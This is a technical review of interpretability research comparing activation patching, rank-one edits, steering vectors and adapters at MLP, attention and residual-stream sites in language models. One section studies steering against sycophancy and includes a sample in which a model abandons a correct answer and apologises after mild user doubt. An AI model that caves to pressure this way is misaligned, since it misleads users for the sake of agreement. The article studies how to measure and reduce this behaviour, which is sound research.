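The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its kernel part was removed, even though patching that part alone cannot change the output. Patching the whole hidden activation, which also replaces the whole MLP output, slightly strengthened the right answer. If this MLP normally passed on information about the order of the names, that patch should have weakened the right answer.

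The middle row is less exact for the residual stream, which has no true equivalent of the kernel. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that leaves all later components unaffected. They instead removed the part that does not affect the queries of three attention heads known to read the signal.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the direction in the real MLP. The patch's success therefore seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network, not on anything it has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden activation will usually reflect the feature, and its down-projection can produce a change in any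 direction.

### Patches and rank-one edits

The same mechanism explains why rank-one edits work in so many layers. Patching along v changes the MLP output by

d = (v · a′ − v · a) W_d v

The rank-one edit W_d + d bᵀ adds (b · a) d to the output. If b · a = 1, the edit has the same effect as the patch on the MLP output at that token. Many vectors b satisfy this, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other outputs least. In the copying network, d is 4 and b can be (0.5, 0, 0.5), which changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 3), so an input of 1 gives 5.

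The equivalence between a patch and an edit is only approximate for the model as a whole, because the edit stays in the weights and acts on every token. Makelov and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. They trained directions for patches that made the model give one subject's answer for another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then converted the patches into edits. The patches and edits had nearly the same effect on the answers. The patches often worked, but they failed without their kernel part, and replacing the whole hidden activation had little effect.

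They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits by changing the hidden activation a along one direction v. An ordinary patch was too weak, so they let v have any length and subtracted (v · a) v. In layers 20 to 35, the result closely matched ROME. Once they removed the kernel part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability.

A rank-one edit can therefore create a new path through an MLP that never stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

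### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary within the kernel, so a direction that correctly represents a feature can also have a component in the kernel.

The counterexample uses the third neuron of the copying network, which does carry the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it outside the kernel is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only that part from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

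However, the result depends on the length of the vector. According to the reply, the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say makes the problem worse. In this example, rescaling removes the problem, because the rescaled patch gives 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has only one output, so the parts of different directions that lie outside the kernel differ only in length. The example is therefore too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, and it tells us little about GPT-2, where the MLP output has 768 dimensions.

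The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the stream direction. Wu and colleagues see 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so removing nearly half of the difference through one of them is substantial. In their experiment on facts, they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may just force one particular answer.

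Wu and colleagues also ran DAS at more sites on the same task. These are the shares of cases in which patching a trained direction in layer 8 had the intended effect on the answer:

| Site in layer 8 | Success |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | about 11% |
| Attention output | about 48% |
| MLP output | about 0% |
| Block output | about 69% |

The MLP output scored about 0% in every other layer too. Both groups therefore agree that attention writes most of the signal and that the MLPs contribute almost nothing. They disagree about what to call a direction that works anyway, and about how well it works. Under either position, a successful intervention inside an MLP is not evidence that the MLP normally carries the feature.

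### What this means for the MLP output

The down-projection W_d removes any part of the hidden activation that lies in its kernel, so that part never reaches the MLP output. Everything in the MLP output enters the residual stream. A difference between the two prompts that lies in the kernel therefore cannot affect a patch along one direction v of the MLP output. If the MLP writes the same amount along v for both prompts, the patch does nothing, which fits the result of about 0% in the table.

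A weaker form of the problem is still possible. A trained direction could combine two others: one along which the MLP output varies but that later layers barely use, and one that later layers use but along which the output does not vary. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead, because all information at a token position has to pass through it.

Adding a steering vector does not require any difference between prompts, so the vector can point in a direction that the MLP does not normally use. This is a second reason, besides the equivalence with the block output, that successful steering at an MLP is not evidence that the MLP normally produces the steered behavior.

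A difference of means measured at the MLP output is somewhat better evidence, because it contains only directions in which the average outputs differ. But the difference the MLP writes may have no effect on the behaviour. Steering also often scales it well beyond its natural size, and later layers may respond to the larger vector in ways they would not respond to the original.

### Localization for steering and for removal

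The same problem arises when steering vectors work better at the supposedly right site than at random ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a difference of means at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

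Wang and Veitch then trained the intervention at each set of heads instead of computing it from averages. It had the same form as a ROME edit, with one vector and a strength that depends linearly on the activation. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training it at all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the best result on its own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

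The first comparison favoured the chosen heads because the researchers selected the heads and computed the vectors from the same activations. In heads where true and false answers are hard to tell apart, a difference of means is mostly noise. The study did not include MLPs, but its argument is not specific to attention, so a similar bias could affect comparisons between MLP outputs and the residual stream. If a difference of means works better at one site, the concept may simply be easier to measure there.

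Localization can still help when the aim is to remove a fact rather than override it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) fine-tuned selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared fine-tuning parts chosen by causal tracing and similar methods with fine-tuning MLPs that seem to look up the fact. For the sports facts, they found these MLPs by training probes on each layer and choosing the layers where the probes rapidly got better at predicting the athlete's sport. For other facts, they first identified the components that turn the stored information into an answer, then the MLPs that supply information to those components.

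Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer came back in multiple-choice questions, or after they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and asked about the other half. When they changed the sports of randomly chosen athletes, editing the lookup MLPs was best at keeping the old answers from returning. Editing the parts chosen by causal tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model, which is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues suggest that causal tracing tends to select the components that extract an answer, so editing them leaves the old information in the model, where it can come out another way.

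These results are consistent with each other if many sites can produce a new answer but fewer can remove the old one. Steering at an MLP output would then usually leave the original information in place. Researchers continue to develop methods that locate a fact before editing it, as in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). Testing edited models for the old answer would show whether locating the fact first is worth the effort.

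### Checks for a claim about an MLP

Someone who only wants to control the output does not need to know what the MLP normally does, and can choose a site by comparing results. A claim that a particular MLP normally produces a behaviour needs other evidence:

- **Replace the whole MLP output** with its value from a prompt without the behaviour. If the MLP matters, the behaviour should weaken. Later layers may compensate for the change, so the direct effect is worth measuring too.
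- **Remove only the proposed direction** from the MLP output by setting its component to the average over both kinds of prompt. Steering shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, while this tests whether the model needs the MLP to write it.
- **Compare the steering strength with normal activity.** The MLP output should differ along the vector between prompts with and without the behaviour, and the effect should appear at a strength within that range.
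- **Find the components that write and read the direction.** Makelov and colleagues did this for their stream direction. Only the attention heads known to send the signal wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that read the signal.
- **Try other layers, random sites and random weights,** and train the intervention equally hard in each case. If these work just as well, success at the chosen MLP is not evidence that it has a special role.
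- **Check for a kernel part** if the direction lies in the hidden activation. A patch that stops working without this part probably relies on a path that the model does not normally use.
- **Test on new prompts and count changed answers.** Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects and sentence templates in their name task, which rules out a direction that only fits the training sentences. Counting answers as well as logits shows whether the effect is large enough to matter.
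- **Look at individual cases.** If the method really finds where a behaviour comes from, prompts with a stronger signal at the MLP should also respond more when someone ablates it.

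## Fixed steering vectors compared across MLP, attention and residual stream

Recent experiments have compared steering sites for sycophancy, toxicity, truthfulness and other behaviours, with conflicting results about which site works best. Attention heads worked best in the most direct comparison of fixed vectors, while the clearest results in favour of the MLP came from methods that scale activations.

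In a standard block, adding a fixed vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the block output, so any difference in results between the two sites must come from the vector, its length or the layer. Much the same is true of attention heads. The attention sublayer adds O_1 z_1 + O_2 z_2 + … to the residual stream, where z_j is the output of head j and O_j is the matrix that maps it to the stream. Adding a fixed vector v_j to z_j therefore adds the fixed vector O_j v_j to the stream between attention and the MLP. Experiments with fixed vectors thus mostly compare where researchers measured the vectors, and only slightly where they added them.

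### Holding on to a correct answer

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to stop models from giving up correct answers under mild pressure. In one example, the model correctly answers that the T. rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model apologizes and switches to the wrong answer. The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

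They first trained linear probes to tell dialogues in which the model gave in from dialogues in which it did not. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and the best probe on an MLP reached 97.3%. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. They then steered with the probe's weight vector w by replacing the activation h with

h + ασ w/|w|

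where a negative α pushes away from giving in. The factor σ is presumably the standard deviation of the activation along w, as in the earlier method that this formula resembles. The table shows the accuracy of the second answer, given after the user's doubt, and the share of correct first answers that the model gave up.

| Intervention | Gemma: second answer correct | Gemma: given up | Llama: second answer correct | Llama: given up |
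|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 48.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Random vector, MLP | 45.1% | 42.6% | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| Random vectors, heads | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Probe, MLP | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Probe, residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Probes, heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models. The MLP probe did worse than no steering in Gemma, and in Llama it did no better than a random vector in the same place. But the percentages fit a test set of only about 164 questions, so each question is worth 0.6 points. If the test set was that size, Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering, 36 of 82 with MLP steering and 31 of 90 with head steering. MLP steering therefore hardly changed how often Gemma gave up a correct answer, and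 its lower accuracy came mostly from four fewer correct first answers.

The same arithmetic weakens the result for head steering in Gemma. Head steering produced 18 more correct second answers, but a net 10 of them came from questions that Gemma had first answered wrongly, and only 8 from correct answers that it kept. The result for Llama is stronger because its whole gain came from keeping more correct answers. Llama gave up 21 of 84 correct answers instead of 44 of 85.

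Genadi and colleagues also reused the best head settings on a different split of TruthfulQA. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.7% in Gemma, close to the original gain, but only from 36.0% to 39.6% in Llama, where the original gain was 12 points. (A heading in the table labels these figures sycophancy rates, but the separate columns for first and second answers and the discussion only make sense for accuracy.)

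Steering more MLP layers did not help. In Llama, with α fixed at −10, accuracy after the challenge was 41.5% with one MLP layer, 38.4% with two and 36.0% with four. With four layers, accuracy on first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%, and some replies became repetitive, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". But Genadi and colleagues applied the full strength at every layer, so the total steering strength grew with the number of layers. Dividing the strength used for one layer among four might have worked better.

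### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

A probe looks for whatever separates two sets of activations most reliably, which need not be the main difference between them. Suppose the two sets have averages μ_1 and μ_0 and are both normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear probe then has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0)

while the difference of means is just μ_1 − μ_0. The probe gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

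For example, suppose the averages differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, and the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 4 and 0.25. The probe's weights w are then (4/16, 1/0.0625) = (0.25, 16), and it classifies about 98% of examples correctly. A push along w with the same length as the difference between the averages changes the first coordinate by only 0.06, instead of 4. If later layers respond mainly to the first coordinate, steering with this probe will work very badly despite its accuracy.

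The probe may also detect words the model has already written. The example dialogues in Genadi and colleagues' paper include the second answer, which begins with an apology when the model gives in and with a polite objection when it does not. An apology is easy to recognize and may have little to do with the choice of answer. In one case, Gemma still apologized after head steering but then gave the correct answer.

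This would fit *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which found that the choice of activations used to build a vector strongly affects steering. Vectors worked best when built from activations at the point where the model is about to carry out the behaviour. Whether the target appears in the text was a poorer guide to choosing activations.

Genadi and colleagues tried more flexible probes with a hidden layer. These detected a strong signal in more attention heads, but steering with them lowered Gemma's accuracy after the challenge from 36.0% to 32.9%. This is weak evidence against flexible probes, because the researchers steered with the weights of the probe's last layer. Those weights apply to the probe's hidden units, so there is no reason to expect them to be a meaningful direction in the head's activation.

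Probe accuracy is also an unreliable way to choose among heads. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) compared it with a causal test. They replaced a head's output with its value from a contrasting prompt and measured how much more likely the contrasting response became. They then steered the top-ranked heads with a difference of means and averaged the success rate over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. When the goal was to make Qwen-14B refuse requests, the average was 0.46 for heads chosen by the causal test, 0.20 for heads chosen by probes and 0.25 for random heads. On the same task in OLMo-13B, heads chosen by probes did best, averaging 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the causal test and 0.28 for random heads.

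A vector's readability also does not reliably indicate how well it steers. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), trained vectors in late layers promoted a clearer set of words than vectors in earlier layers but steered worse.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Braun tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering vector, and for behaviours whose individual pairs of examples had activation differences pointing in similar directions.

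The two results are compatible. Braun compared behaviours, measuring how well examples separated along the steering vector itself. Genadi and colleagues compared sites, using probes that could find any direction that separates the examples. Their best probes were nearly perfect at both the MLP and the residual stream, so probe accuracy could hardly have predicted which site would steer better.

### Pushing parallel answers apart

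*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make a model's answers more varied. The method runs the model several times in parallel on the same prompt. At every token, it computes a different vector for each run, choosing vectors that are perpendicular to one another and spread the runs' activations as widely as possible. The vectors are therefore not fixed, but the method adds them to the activation in the usual way.

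The paper compares two sites on a task in which Gemma-1.1-2B writes 20 tests for a computer program. Together, the tests should run as many lines of the program as possible, so variety helps. One site was the output of the attention heads, before the output projection. The text describes the other as the output of the MLP block, but the table of results labels it "residual stream". The discussion of the results refers to MLP interventions, so the second site was probably the MLP output. The ambiguity would not matter for a fixed vector, but it matters here because the method computes its vectors from the activations at the site.

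These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0.4 (a higher temperature makes sampling more random):

| Site and strength | Tests with valid syntax | Tests that ran | Lines of code reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Attention, 0.1 | 90.4% | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| Attention, 0.5 | 80.3% | 4.4% | 40.0% |
| MLP, 0.1 | 90.8% | 6.6% | 32.5% |
| MLP, 0.5 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

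The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. The results for 0.8 and 1.0 are less trustworthy because the table gives identical figures at both temperatures for MLP steering at the lower strength.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention is the more robust site because it tolerates the higher strength, and they made it their default. But the MLP did much better at the lower strength. At each site's better strength, attention reached more lines of code, while the MLP produced more valid tests and more tests that ran. Two strengths per site are too few to find the best one, and the MLP might have done even better slightly above or below 0.1.

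The two strengths are also hard to compare between sites, because the length of each vector depends on the activations as well as the strength. Its squared length is C‖H‖², where C is the strength in the table, the columns of H are the activations of the 20 runs, and ‖H‖ is the largest singular value of H. If the 20 activations are nearly identical, ‖H‖² is about 20 times the squared length of one of them. A strength of 0.1 then gives a vector 1.4 times as long as the activation, and 0.5 gives one 3.2 times as long. If the activations have equal length and are perpendicular, the vectors are 0.3 and 0.7 times as long as an activation.

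The size of the added vector thus depends on how similar the runs are at each site. A vector added to the attention heads also passes through the output projection, which can shorten it before it reaches the residual stream. Attention may therefore tolerate a higher strength only because the same setting changes the stream less when applied there.

### Comparisons in which the MLP did best

In *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, Wang, Yang and Peng (2024) report the largest advantage for an MLP site. Their method compares activations on positive and negative examples, selects the entries that differ most, and multiplies them by a constant while the model runs. They applied it to the residual stream, the attention heads and the hidden activations of the MLPs in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

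| Site | Toxicity | Truthful and informative answers | Average on seven multiple-choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.7% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| MLP hidden activation | 17.1% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| Attention heads | 34.5% | 76.6% | 70.1% |
| Residual stream | 34.4% | 25.4% | 66.1% |

Steering the MLP worked best by far on toxicity, while steering attention heads worked better on truthfulness and most multiple-choice tasks. On a reasoning task in eight languages, the MLP and the heads both scored about 58%, compared with 54% for the residual stream. The best location also varied by model. In BLOOMZ-7B, the MLP was best or joint best on all three tasks tested.

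The toxicity result agrees with earlier evidence that rescaling MLP neurons can make text less toxic. However, the score comes only from a toxicity classifier, which will also give low scores to bland or broken text, so the comparison also needs a measure of text quality.

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues also scaled selected entries, at most 100 in the whole model. They chose the entries that were most consistently higher or lower in the good example of each pair. The table compares a version for attention heads with one for MLPs. Accuracy is the average over five tests of common sense and arithmetic. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often GPT-5-mini preferred the steered reply than the original.

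| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, heads | Accuracy, MLP | Preference, heads | Preference, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.6% | 61.3% | +16.0 | +22.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 82.8% | 84.0% | +26.5 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 83.2% | 81.5% | +26.0 | +34.0 |

The MLP version won every preference comparison and two of the three accuracy comparisons. The two versions' toxicity scores were within a point of each other in every model, so the MLP's large lead in Wang, Yang and Peng's test may not be general. The gaps between sites in the preference test are fairly uncertain because it used only 200 prompts.

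Both methods scale activations, so their results may not carry over to fixed vectors. When Wang, Yang and Peng replaced scaling with a fixed vector at the same heads, accuracy on a test of cause and effect fell from 78.8% to 71.2%.

When Feng and colleagues used a fixed vector at their chosen MLP entries in Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.1%. This was still about one percentage point higher than an established method that adds fixed vectors to attention heads (81.2%) and a difference of means in the residual stream (81.1%). It is the best result here for fixed vectors at an MLP, but its advantage over the other two methods is small, and they did not choose individual entries in the same way.

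Steering attention worked best when the model had to withstand a user's doubt. Genadi and colleagues suggest this is because only attention moves information between tokens. The heads they selected attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology, so steering them may weaken the influence of those words.

Refusal also seems to depend on attention. Cheng and colleagues blocked a refusal vector from acting directly on the values of later attention heads and, in a separate test, on later MLPs. Blocking the effect on attention weakened steering more. Because their vector was in the residual stream, the result shows which components respond to it but gives little evidence about where to measure or add one.

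### Unequal strengths and unequal searches

Comparing two sites at the same α can be unfair because the push in Genadi and colleagues' formula has length |α|σ, and σ can differ between sites. Suppose σ is 0.5 at the MLP output and 5 in the residual stream. At α = −10, the pushes have lengths 5 and 50. Both end up in the residual stream, so the push applied there directly is ten times as strong as the one applied at the MLP output. Without σ in the formula, both pushes would have length 10, which would be a large change relative to the MLP output but a much smaller one relative to the stream. Genadi and colleagues do not report the strengths or layers used in their main comparison, so readers cannot correct for this.

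The heads also had advantages over the MLP. Genadi and colleagues searched over the number of heads and the steering strength, and the selected heads could be in several layers. They chose the MLP settings from single-layer tests, and their multi-layer MLP test used only one strength.

A larger search can produce a better score by chance if it uses the same questions as the final test. Suppose each setting changes whether the answer is correct on 15% of 164 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. Its measured effect then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of 20 independent settings would appear to raise accuracy by about 5.6 points even though none helps. Neighbouring settings usually give similar results, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still account for part of the heads' lead.

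Gemma 3 rescales the MLP output with a Norm before adding it to the stream. Genadi and colleagues do not specify whether they added the vector before or after this Norm. Adding it before would limit its effect, which might explain why steering the stream scored 7 points higher than steering the MLP in Gemma, while the two were level in Llama, which has no such Norm. This is less likely to explain the heads' lead, because Gemma 3 also has a Norm after attention.

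### Scores that follow the answer letter

Even a fair comparison of steering sites can rank the wrong site first if the score does not measure the intended behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

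The steering vectors mostly raised the scores of the original letters. Averaged over four models, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the alternative by 4.63 with the original lettering. With the five other letterings, the original letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the intended label ranged from −0.97 to +2.18.

The preference for letters emerged in later layers, so a search that picks a late layer for one site and an early layer for another could favor a site for steering toward letters rather than meaning. However, vectors for a set of moral judgments did follow the meaning. The risk should also be smaller when the correct answer's letter varies across training examples, because differences between letters then tend to cancel in the average.

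A steering vector's effect on multiple-choice scores can also differ from its effect on what the model writes. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a published sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score for sycophancy but made written answers more sycophantic. A refusal vector produced a large gain in the multiple-choice score but did not increase written refusals.

Wang, Yang and Peng's truthfulness results show an even larger conflict between multiple-choice scores and generated answers. Scaling the residual stream raised one multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 33.4% to 67.1%, while scaling the MLP or the attention heads raised it to only about 35%. But when the model wrote its own answers, scaling the stream reduced the share that were both truthful and informative to 25.4%, by far the lowest of the three sites.

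### Designing a fair test

A fair test of fixed vectors would separate the choice of vector from the place where it enters the model. It could work as follows in a standard model such as Llama:

1. **Measure every vector on the same text.** Researchers would use the same pairs of prompts and the same token position, just before the model starts to show the behaviour. At each layer, they would compute a difference of means for the attention output, the MLP output, the stream just before the MLP, and the block output.
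2. **Add every vector at the same place.** All these vectors have the same number of entries, so researchers can scale them to the same length and add each to the block output. Any difference in results then comes from the direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) rescales vectors in this way when it compares methods of computing them.
3. **Test the entry point separately.** Adding the same vector before and after one MLP shows how much that MLP's response contributes.
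4. **Compare at equal cost.** Researchers would try a range of strengths, expressed as fractions of the stream's length, and record how much each one worsens predictions on ordinary text. They would then compare the vectors at the same level of damage.
5. **Search equally hard.** Each vector type should get the same number of layers and strengths, with separate questions for choosing the settings and for the final test. If heads in several layers take part, MLPs in several layers should too, with the total strength divided among them.
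6. **Include random vectors.** Several random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect any disturbance produces. In Llama, a random vector reduced sycophancy as much as the MLP probe did.
7. **Judge written answers.** Any multiple-choice questions should also appear with their letters reassigned.

The test would need more than 164 questions. If two vectors lead to different verdicts on 15% of questions, researchers would need about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. They could also calculate Braun's two measures for each vector before steering. If those measures predicted the best site, later users could skip most of the search.

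In models with a norm after the MLP, the vectors should be added after that norm. Interventions that depend on the activation, such as scaling, need a separate comparison.

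## Trained interventions and how closely they match fine-tuning

A fixed steering vector makes the same change whatever the text is about. An adapter computes its change from the current activation, and gradient descent can train it on the same examples used to fine-tune the model's weights. We can therefore compare sites by how closely a small adapter at each one matches the result of fine-tuning. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that the match is closest at the block output. Small adapters there do come close to fine-tuning, but the evidence that the site is the reason is much weaker.

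### How weight changes shift the MLP output

In a gated MLP, the output is m = W_d a, where a = φ(g) ⊙ u is the hidden activation, g = W_g h and u = W_u h. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the input h. Then g changes by W_g δ and u changes by W_u δ. If we keep only the terms proportional to δ, which is accurate for small changes, the output shifts by

Δm = W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (W_g δ) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u δ)]

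where φ′ is the slope of φ. Now suppose we leave h alone and fine-tune the three weight matrices by small amounts ΔW_d, ΔW_g and ΔW_u. The shift is

Δm = ΔW_d a + W_d [φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The two brackets have the same form, and steering reproduces the second if W_g δ = ΔW_g h and W_u δ = ΔW_u h. The term ΔW_d a has no counterpart in the first formula because steering the input changes the neurons' activations but not the output vectors those activations scale.

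For example, take an MLP with one neuron, whose value vector is (1, 0) and whose activation is 4. The output is (4, 0). If fine-tuning changes the value vector to (1, 0.1), the output becomes (4, 0.4). No change to the original MLP's input can produce this output, because the original neuron's output is always a multiple of (1, 0).

*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post by Adila and Cooper on the same project, states the general limit that steering before the MLP cannot reach any part of ΔW_d a outside the span of W_d's columns. This excludes very little in a real model, because the columns usually span every direction, and for any single token some δ will usually have the right first-order effect. But a δ that works for one token will generally be wrong for the next. An adapter before the MLP would therefore need a different and possibly large δ for each token, which is probably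 too much for a small adapter to compute.

Steering after the MLP avoids the problem. A vector added to m can produce any change in m, including ΔW_d a.

### What an adapter can read at each site

Fine-tuning normally changes the attention sublayers and earlier layers too, so it also changes r (the stream just before the MLP). Adila and colleagues argue that steering the MLP output misses this change in r. They measured a small Llama 3.2 model and found that the MLP output was 40 to 70% as long as the block output, depending on the layer. They infer from this that steering the MLP output covers at most 70% of the change that fine-tuning makes.

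The inference doesn't hold, because the figure compares the lengths of the MLP output and the block output, not how much fine-tuning changes them. Suppose the residual stream entering the sum is r = (4, 0) and the MLP output is m = (0, 3). The block output r + m then has length 5, and the ratio is 60%. Fine-tuning might change only m, only r, or both, and we couldn't tell which from the ratio. Any vector can also be added at the MLP output. If r′ and m′ are the fine-tuned values, adding (r′ − r) + (m′ − m) to m gives exactly the fine-tuned block output. For a freely chosen vector, the two steering sites are therefore identical, as the paper notes in an appendix.

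The sites differ in what an adapter can read. A linear adapter at the MLP output m adds Am for some matrix A. One at the block output adds A(r + m), so it can also use anything that attention and earlier layers have written to the residual stream r, even if this MLP does not pass it on. Adila and colleagues consider the extreme case where W_d is zero. The MLP output is then always zero, so an adapter there can add only a constant, while an adapter at the block output can still respond to r.

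The block adapter reads only the sum of r and m. If r and m occupied separate sets of directions, the adapter could pick out m and do everything the MLP adapter can. In real models the directions overlap, and Adila and colleagues derive a formula for the remaining error in terms of angles between subspaces. The error amounts to the share of the MLP adapter's output that no linear function of the block output can predict.

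A one-dimensional example shows how large this can be. Suppose r and m vary independently around zero, with variances of 4 and 1. The squared correlation between m and r + m is then 1/5, so the best block adapter misses 80% of what an MLP adapter does. Correlation is symmetric, so the best MLP adapter also misses 80% of what a block adapter does. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer the block output, and experiments are needed to determine which site holds more useful information.

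### Accuracy compared with full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues placed a small adapter after every block. The adapter adds W_2 φ(W_1 x) to the block output x, where W_1 reduces x to eight numbers and W_2 turns them back into a full-length vector. The main experiments used a linear version without φ. The researchers compared it with LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to the model's weight matrices, and with ReFT, an earlier kind of activation adapter, on six tests covering reading comprehension, common sense, science, two kinds of maths problem and the evaluation of long nested lists. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

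| Model | Block adapter | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.8 |

The last figure for the block adapter leaves out the science test. The block adapters' trainable parameters equaled about 0.04% of the model's parameter count, compared with 0.26 to 0.45% for LoRA. On these tasks, a very small adapter can nearly match full fine-tuning, but the paper's claim that the block adapter consistently beats LoRA doesn't hold for Qwen3-4B.

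Some of the smaller gaps are uncertain. Each adapter score is an average of five runs, but the scores for full fine-tuning come from a single run. In Gemma, LoRA's score on the nested lists had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Gemma also scored only 51.4% after full fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, so an adapter could nearly match fine-tuning there by guessing.

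Reinforcement learning with the linear block adapter raised a small reasoning model's accuracy on school maths problems from 10.2% to 84.3%. With LoRA, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

An intervention can match the accuracy of fine-tuning without reproducing its changes inside the model. Adila and Cooper tried to copy these changes directly by fitting the best linear map from the base model's activation to the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations. The resulting next-word probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than ReFT's were. Adapters trained for the task did much better, so they probably reach similar answers in a different way.

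### ReFT already acts on the residual stream

The large gap between the block adapter and ReFT looks like the best evidence that the intervention site matters. Adila and Cooper classed ReFT as steering MLP outputs, and attributed the block adapter's lead to moving the intervention past the skip connection (the path that carries r around the MLP). The later paper instead describes ReFT as steering the residual stream.

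The later description is correct, because *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) calls the method a residual stream intervention and the example code attaches it to the block output. Unless Adila and colleagues moved the intervention, their table compares two adapters at the same site.

ReFT's main version changes the block output x to

x + Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

where the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a single row u, it replaces the component of x along u with w · x + b, a value computed from the whole activation. If w is zero, this is a clamp. The block adapter drops the requirement that the directions be perpendicular.

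A bigger difference is probably where in the text the two methods act. ReFT acts on only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. Adila and colleagues let it use either the last prompt token or the first seven and last seven, while their own adapter has no such restriction. Fourteen positions give little control over a long nested list, and on the test that used such lists, ReFT fell 16.9 points short of fine-tuning in Llama-3.2-1B and 15.5 in Gemma. ReFT may also be weaker on long answers. In LLaMA-7B it beat LoRA by 80.2% to 74.7% on common-sense questions but lost by 42.6% to 46.9% on maths, and the ReFT paper suggests that the method's effect fades as the answer gets longer.

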